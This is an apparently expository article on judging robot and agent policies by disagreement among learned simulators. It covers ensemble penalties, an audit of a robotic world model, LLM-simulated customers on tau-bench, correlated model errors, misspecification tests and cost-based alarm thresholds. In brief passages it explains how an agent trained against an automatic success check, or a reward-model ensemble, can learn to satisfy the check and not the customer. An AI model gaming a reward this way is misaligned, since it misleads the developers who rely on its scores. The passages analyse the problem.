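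Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) introduced the formula in *MOPO* and gave a reason for it. If the reward function is known, a policy's total reward in the learned simulator differs from its real total only because the network sometimes predicts the wrong next state. Each such error changes the total by at most a constant times the error's size, where the constant depends on how much the later rewards can vary. If *u* is never smaller than the true error and λ is at least that constant, adjusted for discounting, the penalties remove at least as much reward as the errors could have added. The penalised total therefore cannot exceed the real one.

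This guarantee fails if *u* is too small, and a developer cannot check that without knowing the real physics. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the *u* they used in practice had no such guarantee. Each of their networks predicted a standard deviation for its own output, and they used the largest of these as *u* rather than the disagreement between networks. The method still had a higher average score than a very similar one without the penalty in 11 of 12 benchmark tests, all on simulated robots.

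In the same year, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used disagreement directly. They trained four networks and calculated the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

If this exceeded a threshold, they put the imagined robot into a permanent halt state with a very low reward, rather than subtracting the value from the reward. The following year, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties and found that those based on the whole ensemble correlated best with the network's true error.

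Li, Krause and Hutter added the penalty to their own system in *Offline Robotic World Model* (2025). Their extended network, which they later called RWM-U, has five output layers, or heads, that each predict the next measurements, and the penalty is the spread among those predictions. When the penalty's weight, λ, was 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards inside the network's simulation but often could not walk when tested outside it. When λ was 2 or more, the robot often just stood there. A value of 1 gave the best results, though Li and colleagues warn that other tasks may need a different value.

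Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not prevent every failure. According to *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), offline model-based methods can fail even when the simulator makes no errors. Many of them simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. The learning algorithm reaches some states only at the last step. It has to estimate their value but never tries an action from them, so nothing corrects an estimate that is too high. A developer who sees a policy fail therefore can't assume that the simulator was wrong.

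### An audit of the Robotic World Model

Singh's audit, completed in November 2026, tested the system much more severely. Singh, an independent researcher, worked mostly on a 2017 laptop and had no robot. The audit started from what Li and colleagues had released: their code, one trained network and one 200-second recording of trotting on flat ground. The recording came from a physics simulator and contained no falls.

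Singh confirmed that the rebuilt program gave exactly the same outputs as the released code, then trained three new networks on the recording and a policy inside each network. The policies earned imagined rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released network. Singh then tested the policies in a model of the robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. All three new policies fell in every one of 80 trials. The policy trained in the released network fell in 10% of its trials, although later policies fell more often. The released walking policy from Li and colleagues fell only once in 80 trials, so the MuJoCo model was not impossibly hard.

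With the new networks, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, while the same policies fell every time in MuJoCo. Even when Singh gave the networks the true measurements from just before a fall in MuJoCo, they predicted it in at most 12% of cases. The policies had also moved far from anything in the recording. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the released walking policy.

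These three simulators were single networks, which have no spread to penalise. Singh therefore trained a version with five heads on the same recording and applied the penalty. One policy trained in it stood still, and the other fell in every trial. Two policies are weak evidence, but Li and colleagues had reported a related problem in an appendix to their paper. With real recordings of expert walking, which also contained no falls, they found that the penalty alone was not enough for fully stable learning. They attribute this mainly to the lack of data on foot contacts, and suggest adding recordings from a physics simulator that include such contacts.

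More data did not solve the problem for Singh, who generated six million steps in MuJoCo, many of them with noisy or random movements, and trained another five-head network on them. Its heads disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. The policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step, down from 228 steps at first. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in scaling the data and to too little training, so the result doesn't show that broader recordings can't help.

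More accurate networks did not necessarily produce better policies. Singh adjusted the released network slightly on MuJoCo data to produce 18 new versions. All 18 predicted the MuJoCo robot's movements better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that mostly failed to walk. Prediction error on recorded walking measures a simulator's accuracy on familiar movements, but a policy in training tries many others. Running the released walking policy inside each version predicted much better which versions would produce policies that walk. That test needs a policy that already works, and it may only measure how far each version has moved from the original.

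In the released network, the spread ranked errors well but greatly understated their size. Its correlation with error was 0.90 after 100 steps. Any quantity that grows during a run will correlate with error, because errors grow too, but the correlation was still 0.42 after Singh removed the effects of elapsed time and differences between runs. Treated as a standard deviation, the spread should have covered 68% of outcomes but covered only 4.6%. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply it by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 after 100 steps. No single λ can correct for that, because a value that suits the first step makes the penalty nearly five times too small by the hundredth.

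Singh found two design choices that make the heads' predictions too similar. The heads share 89% of their parameters, so they can differ only in how they predict from the same internal summary of the past. The program also feeds their average prediction back to all of them after each step, which keeps their predictions from diverging. Five networks trained separately gave uncertainties that were twice as accurate after 100 steps, but still far too small.

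### Why the networks share a blind spot

Networks trained separately still learn from the same recordings. Suppose each network has to predict a number that is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise. If the recordings contain no falls, the correct answer is always 0, and the easiest way for a network to fit them is to predict 0 everywhere, whatever its starting weights. All five networks then predict that a robot tipping sideways will stay up. Because they agree, the penalty for this error is zero. Comparing the networks cannot reveal this bias because they all share it.

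The networks usually also share a design, and differ only in their random starting weights and in the order or selection of the data. Their disagreement, like that of the driving networks trained in one simulator, shows only where the data did not determine the answer.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested what happens when the physics changes after training. They trained three networks on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. An existing image-recognition network first converts each camera frame into a list of numbers, and the three networks predict the next list. Khan and Šiljak translated the predictions back into block positions, which let them compare the disagreement with the physical error. Partway through each of 200 runs, they changed the conditions and measured the effect on predictions one step ahead:

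| Change | Physical error | Gap between prediction and next frame | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Much more friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, when it happens | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while the disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised the disagreement more than any change in friction did.

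The shove alone is an unfair test because no network could have predicted it. But two steps later, when the input clearly showed the displaced block, the disagreement was still below normal.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the information the networks had learned to use. The program gives the networks the pusher's velocity directly, but they have to infer the block's movement from the images. They learned to use the block's position but not its response to the last push, which is the only visible sign of a slippery floor. If none of the networks use that sign, its presence doesn't change their predictions, so adding more networks would not help. Khan and Šiljak trained their networks far less than the published one they copied, but found that the published network doesn't use the block's response either.

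Disagreement was more useful in ordinary conditions. One step ahead, it ranked physical errors with a correlation of 0.56. Over a long imagined run, which is how a planner would use the networks, its ranking was close to chance. Singh's much better result after 100 steps came from a different system, tested on familiar trotting that may have been in the released network's training data. Khan and Šiljak also cite work by Berger and colleagues on another type of world model, in which imagined runs drift towards familiar states. As they drift, the networks agree more, even as the run moves further from what would really happen.

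As the table shows, the gap between the prediction and the next camera frame did respond to the changes. A robot can monitor this gap while it works, but not during training in imagination, when there is no real next frame to compare with the prediction.

For training, a developer could instead compare the learned simulator with a conventional physics simulator. A physics engine's equations include gravity, so the engine can make a robot fall even if no recording shows a fall. Singh's MuJoCo trials served as a held-out simulator test of this kind and exposed an error the learned simulators shared. Adding recordings of falls and recoveries would address the cause more directly, though Singh has not yet tested this with a full-sized training set.

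### Language models as customers

The mock shop used to train a refund agent is also partly a learned simulator, because a language model plays the customer. Researchers can compare this simulated customer with people by giving both the same tasks. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described such direct comparisons as scarce, but two larger ones followed in 2026. Both used τ-bench, a standard test in which an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders and a program checks whether the final database is correct. Both studied testing, so any conclusion about training is an inference.

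In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people for each task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

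The simulated customers were easier to deal with. They tended to provide all the relevant details at once and rarely complained about mistakes. The table compares one of them, GPT-4o, with the human participants:

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

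Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best language model scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained specially to imitate users or other people did not close the gap. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings made some habits more human but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

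Most general-purpose models therefore share a bias, and averaging them would not remove it. An agent trained on simulated customers who rarely leave out their order number might never learn to ask for it. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that agreement among several simulated users suggests a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but can't replace a test with people.

The automatic check may mislead training too. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these judgments may have been wrong, because a customer can't see the database. But an agent trained with this check as its reward would learn to satisfy the check, whatever the customer thought.

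In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. On 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied by about 3.4 points. By a rough estimate, chance alone would keep the difference within about 4.6 points in 90% of comparisons, and the observed difference was 8.9 points.

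They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, according to whether the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer in none, one, two, three, four or all of five attempts. Their measure of the mismatch is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

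where *sᵢ* is the success rate at difficulty level *i* and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human conversations. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel in this sum, but they can in an average. The average success rate over the six levels was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. That looks like a small gap, yet the mismatch was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of attempts, it managed 39.0%.

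Chance may explain part of the first difference. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail all five attempts 17% of the time, and the researchers picked the hardest tasks because the agent had failed them every time. Chance doesn't explain the second difference as easily. The agent's overall success rate on the shop tasks was about 68%, so luck in the runs at the 60% level would tend to raise the later result, not lower it.

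The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The mismatch was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers but only 39.4% of the African American Vernacular English speakers. A developer who compared five simulated customers could miss this problem if all five wrote standard English.

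Language models can also simulate the tools and websites that an agent uses. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to web tasks or coding. Simulated tools should be easier to check than simulated people, because a developer can often send the same request to the real tool and compare the replies.

### Correlated errors between language models

Simulated customers may not be independent even when they run on models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guesses among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, they agreed in 42% of such cases, compared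 with 13% for random guesses.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also tend to choose the same ones. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that also accounts for how confident the models are.

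In a third data set, twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Kim and colleagues measured each model's errors as differences from human ratings, then correlated those errors between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. As a rough estimate from the earlier formula, an ensemble of five such models would count as about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of them would count as more than about 1.5. This probably understates their variety, because any error in a human rating affects every model's measured error, as a single noisy push of a box does for physics engines.

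These tests covered answers and ratings, and language models might differ more when they play customers. But a developer who picks the strongest model from each of five companies may be picking the five most similar ones. Including a weaker or unusual model could add variety but make the simulation somewhat less realistic.

Similar errors also matter when one language model judges another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. This suggests that a training environment in which related models play both the customer and the judge may reward an agent for mistakes it shares with them.

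Developers have had the same problem with reward models, which are networks that learn to predict human ratings and then score a language model's answers during training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the members came from the same pre-trained language model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In the other, the members were pre-trained separately from different seeds. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model, and separate pre-training made the members differ in more useful ways. Neither eliminated the problem, because training still led the language model to answers that every reward model in the ensemble overrated.

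## Deciding where to withhold trust

A warehouse robot may be safe on dry floors and unsafe on wet ramps, so a developer has to decide whether to trust the learned policy in particular situations, not as a whole. Disagreement among simulators helps with that decision but can't settle it, because simulators also share errors, which disagreement doesn't reveal.

### A procedure for particular situations

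The following procedure combines methods from climate science, cosmology and robotics. It is a synthesis, not an established practice among AI developers.

1. Define the claim. "The policy is reliable" is too vague to test. "The robot falls on fewer than 1% of descents of a wet ramp with a 10-kilogram load" names a situation, an outcome and a standard.
2. Measure the disagreement. Run the policy and its main alternatives in every simulator. Count only differences that exceed the noise floor and are large enough to matter for the task.
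3. Discount duplicates. Give engines that share a contact solver one vote between them, or use weights such as ClimWIP's.
4. Test the policy on simulators left out of its training, and check its stated confidence as well as its score.
5. Check against real data. Compare what the real robot senses with what the simulated robots sensed, then run some real trials.
6. Decide whether to let the robot act, restrict it or collect more evidence.

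More evidence is most useful where the simulators give what the IPCC would call conflicting signals. If a real trial would be too dangerous, the developer can restrict the robot, for example by limiting its load or having a person take over at the ramp.

Cosmologists have used disagreement between simulators to decide which measurements from a galaxy survey to discard. Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, trained networks to estimate properties of the universe from 3,677 numbers that describe how galaxies cluster. Earlier networks, trained on one simulator, had misjudged the clumpiness of matter in simulations from two others. The team therefore compared 500 simulated surveys from the training simulator with 500 from a second one, using the same true values in both. They discarded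 every number whose average differed by more than one standard deviation, which removed just under half of them. The largest difference was 12 standard deviations.

If only chance were at work, such a difference would stay within about 0.1 standard deviations in 90% of comparisons. The cut-off was therefore a judgement about which differences are large enough to matter, rather than a statistical test of whether they are real.

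The networks then did much better on a third simulator, which had not been used in the selection. But on the real survey, networks that were equally accurate in simulation still gave conflicting answers, which suggested that the survey was unlike the training data. In a second step, the team trained the networks to transform the numbers so that the survey looked more like the simulations. After that, the networks largely agreed about the survey, and their estimates were consistent across all three simulators.

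The networks' agreement about the survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because training had rewarded them for making the survey data resemble the simulated data. Pierre and colleagues warn that too strong a transformation pulls the estimates towards the middle of the assumed range, and they chose the weakest one that made the networks agree. The first step also fails to remove any number that both simulators get wrong in the same way.

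### Checks that need no second simulator

A developer with only one simulator can still compare its output with real data. Much of the research on these checks comes from simulation-based inference, in which scientists train networks, such as the CAMELS networks, on simulated data to estimate quantities they can't measure directly. They call a simulator misspecified if none of its settings reproduces the process behind the real data.

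*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) showed that networks can fail badly even on a very simple task. The simulator produced 100 numbers scattered around an unknown value with a standard deviation of 1. The networks had to estimate that value from the numbers' average and standard deviation, so the right answer was practically the average. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the data made the estimates unusable, and two of the three methods gave ranges that did not overlap. Networks retrained from other random seeds failed in different ways, so there was no consistent error to subtract. Combining several retrained networks helped only partly.

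The easiest precaution is to check whether the real data fall within the simulated range. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends doing this with histograms before training any network. Counting galaxies would have been such a check for the network that Nagamine and colleagues tested. But histograms of one quantity at a time can miss unusual combinations. For example, a robot may carry a heavy load at high speed when the simulator covered heavy loads and high speeds only separately.

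Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole sets of inputs, including such combinations. It needs a similarity function *k*, which equals 1 for two identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become more different. If *x* and *x′* are simulated inputs and *y* and *y′* are real ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over all pairs. In words, it is the average similarity among the simulated inputs, plus the average similarity among the real ones, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel and the result is zero.

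Suppose a robot's foot slips 0 and 1 centimetres in two simulated steps and 3 and 4 centimetres in two real ones. With the common kernel *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2), and counting each slip's similarity to itself, the average similarity is 0.80 within each group and 0.04 between them. The squared MMD is therefore 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.04, or about 1.5. If the real slips had also been 0 and 1 centimetres, the squared MMD would have been 0.

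Small samples differ by chance, so the developer also needs to know how large an MMD chance alone can produce. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, estimate this by repeatedly drawing simulated samples of the same size as the real one and recording the MMD value that only 5% of them exceed. They flag a real sample if its MMD is above that value. They compute MMD on short numerical summaries of the data, produced by a network, instead of on the raw data.

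They tried this on a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany. They altered the model by leaving out one part at a time, then counted how often the test noticed that the resulting outbreaks didn't come from the original:

| Part left out | Detected from 1 outbreak | Detected from 2 | Detected from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| The reporting of cases | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
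| A "carrier" stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

The misspecification test did not flag the real German case numbers for March and April 2020, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the model was well specified for that period. That seems too strong, because the test had data from only one outbreak. By their figures, it would have missed an error as large as omitting the carrier stage more than a third of the time.

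Other results are less favourable. In *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026) object that MMD is noisy unless many independent data sets are available. They instead train a network to estimate how probable a data set is under the simulator, and raise an alarm if the real data are less probable than nearly all simulated data. On small artificial outbreaks, with a 5% threshold, this test detected two clearly wrong epidemic models only 42% of the time. Small errors are even harder to detect. In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), an MMD alarm triggers a correction for contaminated data, but low levels of contamination did not set it off.

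The choice of summaries also determines what a test can detect. In one of Schmitt and colleagues' experiments, a network that reduced each data set to two numbers missed errors in the simulated noise, while one that kept four numbers detected them. But these errors hardly affected the two-number network's estimates, because it ignored the features that were wrong. For a robot, this suggests comparing the internal features that the policy uses rather than raw camera images, in which a harmless change of lighting could trigger a warning.

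Developers can also run the simulator with the settings that the network inferred from a real observation, and check whether the results resemble that observation. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), a mismatch can mean either a wrong inference or a wrong simulator, and a match doesn't prove that both are right. The check also depends on what the developer compares. appliedAI's *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference* describes an epidemic simulator that ignores delays in weekend reporting, which move some cases to Monday. Comparing the height and date of the peak could easily miss this error, but comparing Sunday and Monday case counts would reveal it.

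Calibration tests, which are common in this field, can't replace any of these checks. They measure whether a network's uncertainty estimates are accurate on new runs of its own training simulator. As *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) points out, they use no real data, so they can't show that the simulator is wrong.

### Familiar inputs with wrongly simulated consequences

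A real floor may look like the simulated floors but have less grip. Comparing camera images would not reveal the difference, and the robot would slip. The correct answer has changed even though the inputs are familiar, as may also have happened with the cosmology networks' estimates of clumpiness. A developer could apply MMD to situations, actions and results together, which would test the consequences as well as the inputs. This suggestion is an inference from research on inputs, and it requires records of what happened to a real robot after each action.

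Simulators with different consequences can produce the same data, as in Chatha and colleagues' work on outbreaks. Their test hardly ever distinguished a disease that leaves people permanently immune from one that gives only temporary immunity. They suggest that the two look the same when immunity fades slowly. The data covered only ten time steps, and the difference could still matter a great deal for later outbreaks.

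A simulator can match all the observations and still mislead. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a constant offset, which can be adapted to a robot. Suppose a network estimates a box's weight from a force sensor, and the simulated sensor reads 1 kilogram too high. The network learns to subtract 1. A real 5-kilogram box produces a reading of 5, which is familiar from training, and the network estimates 4 kilograms. If the developer checks backwards by simulating a 4-kilogram box, the simulated sensor also reads 5, so the check passes. Taking more readings only makes the network more confident in the wrong weight.

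Checking a few cases with known answers would expose the error. Ruhlmann and colleagues use such cases to correct networks, combining between 10 and 1,000 real or highly accurate ones with 50,000 simulated ones. Even small sets could improve the estimates substantially, although severe errors in complex data may need larger ones. The size of the mismatch between real and simulated data is a poor substitute for known answers. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) notes that it doesn't by itself determine whether a useful correction is possible.

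### How many failures an alarm catches

An example shows how these limits affect an alarm based on disagreement. Suppose a robot would fail in 100 of 1,000 situations, 60 because of errors particular to some of the simulators and 40 because of errors that all the simulators share.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures from particular errors | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Failures from shared errors | 2 | 38 | 40 |
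| Successes | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 142 | 858 | 1,000 |

The share of failures caught, the share of alarms that are right and the failure rate among situations without an alarm are

$$\frac{52}{100} = 52\%, \qquad \frac{52}{142} \approx 37\%, \qquad \frac{48}{858} \approx 5.6\%$$

A situation that triggers the alarm is more than six times as likely to end in failure as one that doesn't. But trusting the robot wherever the alarm is silent still leaves a failure rate of 5.6%, down from 10%. Even if the alarm caught all 60 failures from particular errors, the rate would only fall to 4.5%.

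The alarm goes off for 10% of the successes but only 5% of the failures from shared errors. It misses most of those failures because the simulators agree on the same wrong answer.

Overall accuracy would be misleading here. The alarm is right in 862 of the 1,000 situations, or 86%, while an alarm that never went off would be right in 90%. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common failures are. If the robot failed in 1% of situations, and the alarm caught the same proportion of failures and wrongly flagged the same proportion of successes, only about 5% of alarms would be correct.

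A developer needs real trials to estimate these figures. Treating one simulator as the truth, as in climate science's model-as-truth test, would leave out failures caused by errors that the simulators share. The alarm would then appear to catch 83% of failures instead of 52%.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Schmitt and colleagues fix their alarm's false alarm rate at 5%, which takes no account of what errors and delays cost. Ordinary decision theory does. Let *c*_F be the cost of a failure and *c*_D the cost of withholding the robot, for example while it waits for a person to do the job. If withholding always prevents the failure, it is worthwhile when the probability of failure *p* satisfies

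$$p > \frac{c_D}{c_F}$$

With a failure costing $100 and a person's help costing $10, the developer should withhold the robot wherever its chance of failing exceeds 10%. The total costs for the 1,000 situations in the example are:

| Rule | Help costs $5 | Help costs $10 | Help costs $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never withhold | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Withhold when the alarm goes off | $5,510 | $6,220 | $10,480 |
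| Always withhold | $5,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Following the alarm is the best of the three rules only if the delay from getting help is between 5.6% and 37% as bad as a failure. The robot fails 5.6% of the time when there is no alarm and 37% of the time when there is one. If the delay is less bad than this range, getting help is worthwhile even without an alarm, and if it is worse, even an alarm doesn't justify it.

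Most measures of disagreement vary by degree, so the developer can also move the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would flag another 100 situations, including 7 failures. If each failure costs $100 and each request for help costs $10, lowering the threshold would save $700 in failures but add $1,000 in help, so the developer should keep the current threshold. If help cost $5 per request, the change would be worthwhile. The developer should keep lowering the threshold as long as the newly flagged situations fail more often than *c*_D/*c*_F, the cost of help divided by the cost of a failure.

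Lowering the disagreement threshold is a poor way to catch failures caused by errors that the simulators share. The simulators disagree no more in those failures than in successes, so the developer would have to flag a great many safe situations as well.

### Testing situations without an alarm

Developers usually run real-world trials in the situations where simulators disagree, since those look the most dangerous. But a developer who tests only there learns nothing about failures that occur when the simulators agree. A few trials in randomly chosen situations where they agree give a direct estimate of how common those failures are.

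If the robot fails in 3 of 50 such trials, or 6%, we would expect about 51 missed failures across all 858 situations without an alarm, close to the true 48. The estimate is rough, because the 95% range for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 17%. With 11 failures in 200 trials, the range would narrow to about 3% to 10%.

Fifty successes in a row still allow a failure rate of almost 6%, by the calculation used earlier for networks that pass on several simulation codes. The claim about the wet ramp requires that the robot fall on fewer than 1% of descents, and showing this would take about 300 descents without a fall. If running that many is impractical, the developer can defend only a weaker claim.

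The developer learns more by concentrating the trials where the simulators probably share an error, for example on wet floors if none of them represents water. The estimate of the overall failure rate then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 150 of the 858 situations involve wet floors, and the robot fails in 7 of 30 trials there and in none of 20 on dry floors. The raw failure rate is 7 out of 50, or 14%. But applying each floor type's rate to all its situations gives about 35 failures among the 150 wet ones and none among the 708 dry ones, which is about 4% overall. The developer also learns where to restrict the robot, since it failed in almost a quarter of the wet trials without any warning from the simulators.

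Once the robot is in use, people can keep recording its failures in situations where it acts without an alarm. But if a person takes over whenever there is an alarm, the developer will never find out even if the robot could have handled most of those situations. The robot should therefore sometimes attempt these tasks too, under supervision and where a failure would do little harm.
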